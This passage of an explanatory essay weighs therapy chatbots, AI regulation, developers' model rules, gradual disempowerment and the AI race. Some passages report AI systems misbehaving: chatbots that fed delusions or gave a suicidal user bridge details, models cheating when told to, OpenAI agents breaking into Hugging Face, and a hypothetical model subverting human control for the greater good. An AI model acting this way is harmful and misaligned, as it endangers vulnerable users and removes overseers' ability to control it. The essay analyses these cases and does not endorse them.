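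A Swedish trial came closer to isolating the machine's contribution. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, gave people a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to test their fears and change how they respond to them. Four of the six groups received written comments on their exercises about once a week. Either a human therapist wrote the comments, or a language model drafted them and a psychologist checked them. The researchers told half of these people the truth about the source and misled the rest, who had agreed beforehand that they might be deceived.

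Neither the actual source of the comments nor the source people were told made a detectable difference to their symptoms or to how well they felt they worked with the therapist. But the trial ended early, with 263 people instead of the planned 480. The best estimate was that human comments did better by 1.2 points on a 68-point scale. The true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 5.9 points in favour of the human comments to 3.6 in favour of the AI's. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a disadvantage of up to 3.3 points for the AI, so they could not conclude that it was good enough.

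People who took the course without comments also did about as well as those who got them, though fewer than half of the group without comments answered the final questionnaire. If the comments made no difference, whoever wrote them, the trial provides little evidence about whether a machine can replace a therapist. It would suggest that most of the benefit came from the course itself, which was adapted from a self-help book.

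*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a specialised therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment among 185 adults. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with no treatment. There was no significant difference between them, though the trial was too small to rule one out. Still, a specialised chatbot's advantage may lie in how it responds when someone is in danger, and a company that sells one should not assume that it is better at relieving ordinary symptoms.

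### People in danger

These trials provide little evidence about the patients a chatbot could harm most, because researchers usually exclude them. The Kai trial excluded people with psychosis or acute suicidality, and the Swedish trial those at significant risk of suicide. Yet 11 people in the Swedish trial, about one in ten of those who answered, reported suicidal thoughts at the end. The researchers did not attribute any serious harm to the treatment, but the result shows that a chatbot's owner cannot screen people once and then assume they are safe.

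Moore, Grabb and colleagues tested such situations in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025). They gave language models messages from fictional people with delusions, suicidal thoughts and other symptoms. In one message, a person insisted that he was already dead. In another, someone who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges, and some chatbots supplied the information without addressing the danger. Human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, compared with at most about 80% for the models.

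Delusions are difficult for these models because training tends to make them agreeable. If a man believes his neighbours are poisoning him, a therapist might gently help him examine that belief, but an agreeable chatbot may help him develop it. Better training could reduce this fault, and some companies have made progress. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model met its standards in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. It also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The model should fail less often in ordinary conversations than in a test made of hard cases, but if it failed only 1% of those people, that would be more than 10,000 a week. A July 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, still found substantial gaps in the safety and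 consistency of leading models, especially in longer conversations, and advised against letting them make high-stakes decisions unsupervised.

Some of the harm is already on record. In 2023, while closing its telephone helpline, the US National Eating Disorders Association had to withdraw its chatbot, Tessa, for giving dieting advice to people who might have had eating disorders. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

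Such cases cannot show how often chatbots cause harm. Nor can they show whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to, because a person who was talked out of suicide does not appear in a lawsuit. The trials don't settle either question. The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found no study that attributed a serious adverse event to a chatbot, but many of the studies didn't report on adverse events.

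Clinicians can supervise a chatbot through automatic alerts. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, about 8% of users triggered an alert, a clinician reviewed every one, and nobody needed an urgent telephone call. But that study also excluded people at higher risk. Alerts help only if the system detects the right messages, and when Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 chatbots, they found that the reported failures included missed suicidal thoughts.

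### A treatment or a relationship

Some therapy resembles medicine. A woman who is afraid of spiders wants to stop being afraid, and if a program's exercises let her walk into her cellar, she has got the help she wanted. The standard for such cases is clear, and McCarthy's test of whether the treatment works is the right one.

Other people see a therapist because they don't know what they want. A woman may be unsure whether to forgive her father, or whether her unhappiness is an illness or a reasonable response to her marriage. A questionnaire can record that she sleeps better, but nobody can mark her decision right or wrong. If a program steers her towards whatever lowers her score on the questionnaire, it makes a value judgement for her.

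Therapists have long thought that their relationship with a patient helps the patient recover. If that is the relationship's only value, a machine that achieves the same recovery has successfully replaced it. But Carl Rogers, whose style ELIZA's best-known script parodied, wrote in 1957 that the therapist must really feel acceptance and empathy, and that the client must perceive this to some degree. A machine without feelings could at most create the perception. The Swedish trial is slight evidence that the perception doesn't matter much, at least for written comments on exercises.

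Being understood may also be worth something apart from recovery. A patient may value that her therapist knows the worst thing she has done and still thinks well of her. If she learned that the therapist was a program, she would lose this even if her symptoms never returned, and we could not use her symptom scores to show that she was wrong to mind.

But some patients prefer not to talk to a person. Jacobson thought people felt comfortable with Therabot because it would not judge them. *Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of two AI therapies for social anxiety, cites evidence that patients may reveal more to a machine for this reason, although their bond with it remains limited. The argument from relationship therefore supports telling patients that they are talking to a machine and letting them see a human therapist if they want to, but it gives little reason to take the machine away from a patient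 too ashamed to tell anyone else.

He may come to rely on the chatbot too much. In the Kai trial, very lonely students used it about twice as much as students who were not lonely, and students who used it more improved more. But Shoshani and colleagues warn that strong attachment to a chatbot could make people lonelier or less inclined to seek human company. A trial of a few months is too short to show which effect is stronger.

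### Patients with no therapist

Many people do not have the option of seeing a therapist instead of using a machine. Olisaeloka and colleagues write that up to 85% of people with mental disorders get no care, especially in poorer countries. They also cite a survey of American adults with mental health conditions in which nearly half of those who used language models had used them for psychological support. Refusing to approve therapy chatbots will not stop these people from using machines, and may leave them with only untested ones.

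The fact that a good therapist would be better doesn't justify withholding a chatbot that helps a patient like this. Anyone who wants to withhold it has to show that its risks outweigh its benefits *to her*, or that its harm to others justifies leaving her without help. Weizenbaum's fear for human culture is an argument of the second kind, and acting on it would place a heavy burden on a depressed woman who has no other help.

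However, the lack of a therapist does not make every substitute acceptable. She should know that she is talking to a machine and what the tests of it found, and she needs a way to reach a person in a crisis. A self-help course may also help her as much, with less risk of telling her something dangerous. The government or insurer responsible for her care should not count her as treated and stop training therapists, since the shortage of therapists was the reason for giving her a machine.

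### Illinois and the regulators

Illinois chose a near-ban. On 1 August 2025 its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, under which nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not let AI:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate with clients therapeutically;
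- produce recommendations or treatment plans that she has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

She may still use AI to schedule appointments, send bills, keep notes, look for trends in anonymised data and find other services for a client. If the AI records or transcribes a session, the client must first agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use does not count. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

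The state's main public argument was about competence. Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* quotes Mario Treto, head of the state's licensing department, objecting to programs that "generate responses that harm patients". But the act makes no exception for a program that turns out to help them. A therapist in Chicago could not give her clients Therabot even if she read every message. Whether she could copy the Swedish trial is less clear. The act permits AI recommendations that a professional approves, but elsewhere it limits her to uses that involve no therapeutic communication. In that trial the psychologist approved every message unchanged, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the checking was superficial.

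The act also exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. It may therefore not cover a company whose general chatbot never claims to offer therapy, although people tell that chatbot the same things they would tell a therapy chatbot. The law could restrict Therabot more than ChatGPT, which has been tested less as a treatment.

Baker Botts' *Illinois Enacts First in the Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy* calls the act the first state law to regulate AI specifically in professional mental health care, though Utah and Nevada had passed related laws earlier in 2025. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and limits what companies may do with users' data. Nevada forbids companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. California and New York require operators of companion chatbots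 to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. These requirements apply even if the company never mentions therapy, so they cover some products that the Illinois act may miss.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker claims it treats a disease, but generally leaves alone products that promise only wellness. A company has to produce evidence if it says its chatbot treats depression, but can often avoid this by calling the same chatbot a supportive companion. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for that purpose. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, closed its app in 2025, and its founder partly blamed the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements.

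### What would change each side's mind

A better machine would answer some of the objections to computer therapy, but for others its quality is beside the point.

| Objection | Would a better machine answer it? | What evidence would count |
|---|---|---|
| It misses people in danger or encourages delusions | Yes | A closely supervised trial that includes high-risk patients and counts missed crises |
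| It does no more than a self-help book | Yes | A trial large enough to compare the two |
| People come to depend on it and withdraw from others | Perhaps, though a more appealing machine could make this worse | Several years of records of how often patients see friends and family |
| It leads patients to see themselves as objects | Not if any machine has this effect | Interviews that compare how patients of machines and of people describe themselves |
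| Therapy requires one person to understand another | Only if the machine could really understand and care | No trial of symptoms |

Anyone who agrees with McCarthy should change their mind if patients in a long trial lost their symptoms but became more isolated or stopped thinking that their choices mattered. By McCarthy's reasoning about lobotomy, the program would not have cured them. Weizenbaum's followers should give up his claim about self-image if patients treated by machines described themselves much as patients treated by people did. They could still object that nobody had listened to those patients, but they could no longer claim the treatment had damaged them.

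## Building AI meant to replace human choice in general

The companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) want systems that can do most of what people do, and they expect customers to find the uses. They have no particular decision in mind, unlike a hospital that buys a triage program and knows which decision it is handing over.

### When the capability comes first

Somebody has to propose buying single-purpose software, which gives other people a chance to object. A benefits agency that wants a fraud detector has to describe what the program will decide, find the money and choose a supplier, and a minister can ask Moor's two questions at any of these stages. But suppose the agency already pays for a general AI system to write letters. A caseworker with forty files left pastes one in and asks whether the claimant had good cause to miss an appointment. The answer looks sensible,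 so the caseworker does the same with the next file. Within a month the system is in effect deciding who had good cause, though nobody proposed that it should.

The burden of proof shifts too. Supporters of the fraud detector had to show that it would decide better than a person. Once a general system is on every desk, anyone who wants a person to decide has to explain why the agency should keep paying for decisions it can get for almost nothing. It is also harder to establish that a general system is competent, because its developer cannot test it on every decision that somebody may give it.

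Developers can reply that power companies never asked what each household would do with electricity, and that governments regulate dangerous appliances one at a time. They are partly right, since a law that requires a person to decide dismissals applies to a general system as much as to any other. But a general system can make thousands of kinds of decision as soon as it is released, and lawmakers take much longer to regulate them. California needed two attempts to pass a law on automated discipline and dismissal.

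### What the developers say they want

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Judges, doctors and caseworkers do economically valuable work, so a system that met this definition could probably make many of the decisions that people now make for a living. The definition covers only what the system can do, not whether it should take over any of these jobs.

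OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that they were not building "systems that replace human judgment about what matters". They thought automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that deciding what is worth doing would remain a key role for people.

This resembles Moor's proposal to leave basic goals to people and consider other decisions case by case, and it has the same weakness. When the benefits program chose its threshold, it ranked the agency's goals. Similarly, if a health service tells a system to improve patients' lives, the system has to decide how much pain an extra year of life is worth, which is a judgement about what matters.

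OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to pause or release a system. Its AI agents did very little high-level planning. Among their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention.

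But by mid-August the research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, a researcher who spent two hours a day checking the agents' work would have about five minutes for each hour of it. If the ratio keeps rising, people may still choose the projects but have to rely on the agents' own summaries to find out how the work went.

### The rules they write for their models

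AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then those of companies that build products on the model, then the user's instructions. The model may not adopt goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or enforcing morality. If a user has fallen out with a colleague, for example, the model can suggest what to write but must never contact the colleague on its own initiative. For longer tasks, the model must stay within limits agreed with the user, even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest.

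OpenAI applies the same principle to its own mission. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. Its explanation is close to Moor's value question: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. OpenAI also wants rules that people can read and debate, because a model told only to be helpful and safe would settle every hard case itself.

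Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) tells the company's model, Claude, to weigh costs against benefits and "make a judgment call" when a request might do harm. The values to consider include privacy, the rule of law, animal welfare and people's right to self-determination, in no particular order. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude may express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs.

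Anthropic places the requirement not to undermine human oversight of AI above all this, though only "during the current phase of development". That wording suggests an objection based on competence, which could lapse once people had good reason to trust the models. A University of Oxford commentary lists some things Claude must never do, including trying to disempower humanity or help a group seize illegitimate control.

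A contributor to *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong forum discussion, says some people prefer OpenAI's approach because a model with long-term goals might conclude that it had to subvert human control for the greater good, while a model that only follows the day's instructions has less reason to. But obedience gives more power to whoever gives the instructions, as in the dice experiments, where models often cheated when people told them to. Anthropic's approach offers some protection against bad instructions, but it moves more value judgements from people to the model. Anthropic notes that Claude's choices are more like policies than individual decisions, because so many people send it similar messages.

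Publishing a rule does not guarantee that the model will follow it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their own developers' rules, using a model from the same company to mark the answers. Anthropic's models complied about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The test used older models and earlier versions of the rules, and the marking was sometimes too literal. For example, several models lost marks for explaining how to give CPR in an emergency because OpenAI's rule asked for only generic advice.

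Even if models followed them perfectly, both companies' rules would mainly stop a model from taking decisions that nobody gave it. They would do much less to stop people from giving decisions away. An obedient model would sentence a burglar if a court asked it to, and a model that weighed costs and benefits might too. OpenAI does forbid using its models to erode participation in civic processes, which might prevent a government from replacing juries but would hardly apply to the caseworker with forty files.

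### Research that should not be done

Weizenbaum thought people should object before anyone built the machine. In his 1976 book he described two kinds of computer application that people should avoid or approach with the utmost caution. The first kind, which he called obscene, included replacing people in work that requires respect, understanding and love. The second kind would have irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, and would meet no pressing need, or only one that people could readily meet in another way. His example of the second kind was automatic speech recognition.

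Speech recognition now helps people who cannot type, so it is a weaker example today. But Weizenbaum's test is still useful for general AI, whose side effects could be large and hard to reverse. Its developers would say that it meets a pressing need, such as curing disease, but narrower systems might meet the same need. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and helps biologists look for drugs, and it cannot decide court cases or benefit claims. Weizenbaum's test would count against building a general replacement if programs like this could produce most of the medical gains, but it would not clearly forbid one if they could not.

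### The Turing trap

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson objected more to the aim of imitating people than to powerful AI itself. His paper *The Turing Trap* (2022) traced this aim to Turing's imitation game and accepted that human-like AI could bring higher productivity and more leisure. He argued that workers replaced by machines lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. Workers keep that power when machines help them do new things, and he thought such machines also create far more value. Yet he thought technologists, business executives and policymakers had excessive incentives to automate.

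Suppose a hospital buys a program that helps nurses detect infections early. The hospital still needs the nurses, so they can demand a share of the savings. They can also refuse to discharge a patient who is too ill to leave. If the program replaces them, they lose their wages and the power to refuse, which might have protected the patient.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb challenged this distinction in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). Orange Pill Wiki's *The Turing Trap* quotes their reply that "one person's substitute is another's complement". Satellite navigation, for example, can substitute for the knowledge of streets that London's black-cab drivers spend years acquiring, but it has also let many people without that knowledge drive for a living. A developer often cannot tell in advance whether a tool will replace people or assist them, because this depends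 partly on who uses it.

Recent evidence partly supports both sides. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread job losses, but found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A tool can therefore help experienced workers while giving beginners, like the young magistrate whose minor cases go to a program, fewer chances to learn.

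### How reasonable delegations add up

A society could lose control of its institutions without any machine seizing power and without anyone making an obviously foolish decision. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out how this might happen:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy.
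2. They also do so because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and states need workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. Competition pushes each organisation to hand work and decisions to AI once AI does them better or more cheaply. Those that refuse lose out to those that do not.
4. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to make them do so.
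5. Losses in one area cause losses in another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, for instance.
6. People may eventually be unable to influence what happens to them, or even to secure what they need to live.

Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending. It needs them to stay healthy and content enough to work. If taxes on AI companies later supply that 80%, the government loses much less revenue by treating its citizens badly. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil-funded states, which have often depended less on their citizens and listened to them less. A government would also depend less on its citizens for the use of force if automated weapons replaced soldiers who could refuse an order.

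The obvious remedy is for a government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would protect people from poverty, but it might make things worse because they would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

People's overall influence could shrink even if every AI system followed its instructions perfectly, so this argument holds under the equal-accuracy assumption. Better machines would strengthen it, because organisations would have more reason to use them. Judging proposals one at a time may therefore not be enough. A welfare office, a bank and an army could each have a good case for its own system, and none of them would be responsible for the combined effect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring that effect, for example by tracking what fraction of major corporate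 decisions AI systems make.

The argument is a forecast, and several of its steps could fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while organisations still needed many people, those people would keep some of their power. States also look after many citizens who neither work nor fight, such as pensioners, although pensioners vote and have children who work. Norway has received large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. Its example suggests that people should secure their rights before their government stops needing them.

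### "If we do not, others will"

Developers often answer calls for restraint by saying that somebody else would build the technology anyway. The argument is easier to assess with only two developers, A and B, who can each build a general replacement or hold back. In the table, higher numbers mean outcomes a developer prefers, taking into account its profits, its own safety and its hopes for the world.

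| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| **A builds** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by building and 8 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 4 by building and 2 by holding back. A therefore does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both build and get 4 each, although each would have got 8 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

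The argument justifies building only if B will build whatever A does, no enforceable agreement is within reach, and A's entry makes things better than if B built alone. The last condition fails if a race leads both developers to skip safety tests. If the result of both building were then worth only 1 to A, A should hold back even though B would not. To justify building to everyone else, A also has to show that its entry is better for *them*. A may say that it is more careful than B, but B probably thinks the same about itself.

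If an agreement is possible, A has a reason to seek one, because 8 in the table is better than 4. Suppose that A has to pause first to show it is serious, and that building now would end any chance of agreement. If the pause fails, A gets 2. Pausing is the better choice if it has more than a one-in-three chance of leading to an agreement. If A could resume work after a failed pause and still get 3, a chance of more than one in five would be enough.

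A promise in OpenAI's charter could end such a race. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. But OpenAI would work out the details case by case, so a rival cannot be sure that it would qualify.

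A developer can also pause alone for a short time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it put extra restrictions on its model Astra, and the computing power devoted to such models fell by a further 59% in a week across the training and experiments it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of what this freed, so an agreement would need to cover computing power as well as particular models.

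None of this shows that building leads to a good outcome. In the table, both developers end up worse off, by their own judgement, than if they had both held back. Someone who takes a wallet from a park bench may be right that the next passer-by would have taken it, but that does not make it his. On Blog@CACM, the philosopher and computer scientist Robin Hill described a related mistake, the "artificialistic fallacy", in which people assume that AI is progress and therefore good, often by treating progress as inevitable and the inevitable as justified. Ozbekhan had already criticised much the same step from "can" to "ought". Hill added that discussions of AI ethics rarely mention the option of turning a system down.

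Altman and Pachocki admit that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". They want an international organisation that could, among other things, slow development when necessary. That is a reasonable conclusion from the table, but no such organisation exists yet, and their company is still choosing to build.

### The case for going on

The best reasons for building such AI do not depend on what rivals do. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) predicts that AI will greatly improve people's quality of life, especially through new science. OpenAI also hopes that automated researchers will help make AI safer and build defences against dangerous systems. It adds that these benefits do not show that it should pursue rapid self-improvement, in which AI systems quickly build better ones. It also says it does not yet know how to keep that process safe throughout.

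If the hopes for medicine are right, delaying advanced AI would lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed all 8 billion people by more than about 0.4 percentage points, but nobody can measure that chance accurately enough to settle the matter. The calculation also leaves out future generations and the possibility that people survive but lose control of their lives. Still, anyone who calls for delay should admit that some people would die because of it, as some patients do when a hospital turns down a better diagnostic program.

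Past warnings about AI have sometimes been wrong. Altman recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and now considers that worry misplaced. This is a good reason not to treat every new capability as a catastrophe, but a false alarm about a weak model is little evidence about a much stronger one.

Delegation can also give people more choice. Altman and Pachocki expect AI to help people understand a legal decision or start a small business. Someone who cannot follow a contract is freer to refuse it if a program explains its terms, and someone who does not want to make the decisions in a tax return can hand them over and spend the evening as they like.

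Delegating a decision to a machine best preserves human choice when the person who delegates also bears the consequences and can take the decision back. A claimant gains no choice when her caseworker delegates her case. A person may also become less free to choose whether to delegate if everyone else does and she can no longer get a job or rent a flat without using the same systems.

### Where the dispute stands

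In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Scientific agreement would answer an objection from competence. Requiring public support as well lets people ask the value question before the capability exists, and reject a machine even if scientists consider it safe.

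The argument in 2026 has been more about speed. A July letter was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. A company can take that step alone without giving up much. Coordinating the pace is the step that could move the developers from 4 to 8, but it requires rivals to agree and may need a government to enforce the agreement.

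The American government has refused to slow AI development. In late September President Donald Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

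Altman has written that key decisions about AI should be made democratically and not only by AI companies. An elected president's refusal has some democratic authority, though few voters can have chosen him for his views on superintelligence. If he refuses because China would build it anyway, the table applies again with countries in place of companies. That reason would justify going ahead only if no agreement with China were possible, and nobody can know that without seriously trying to reach one.
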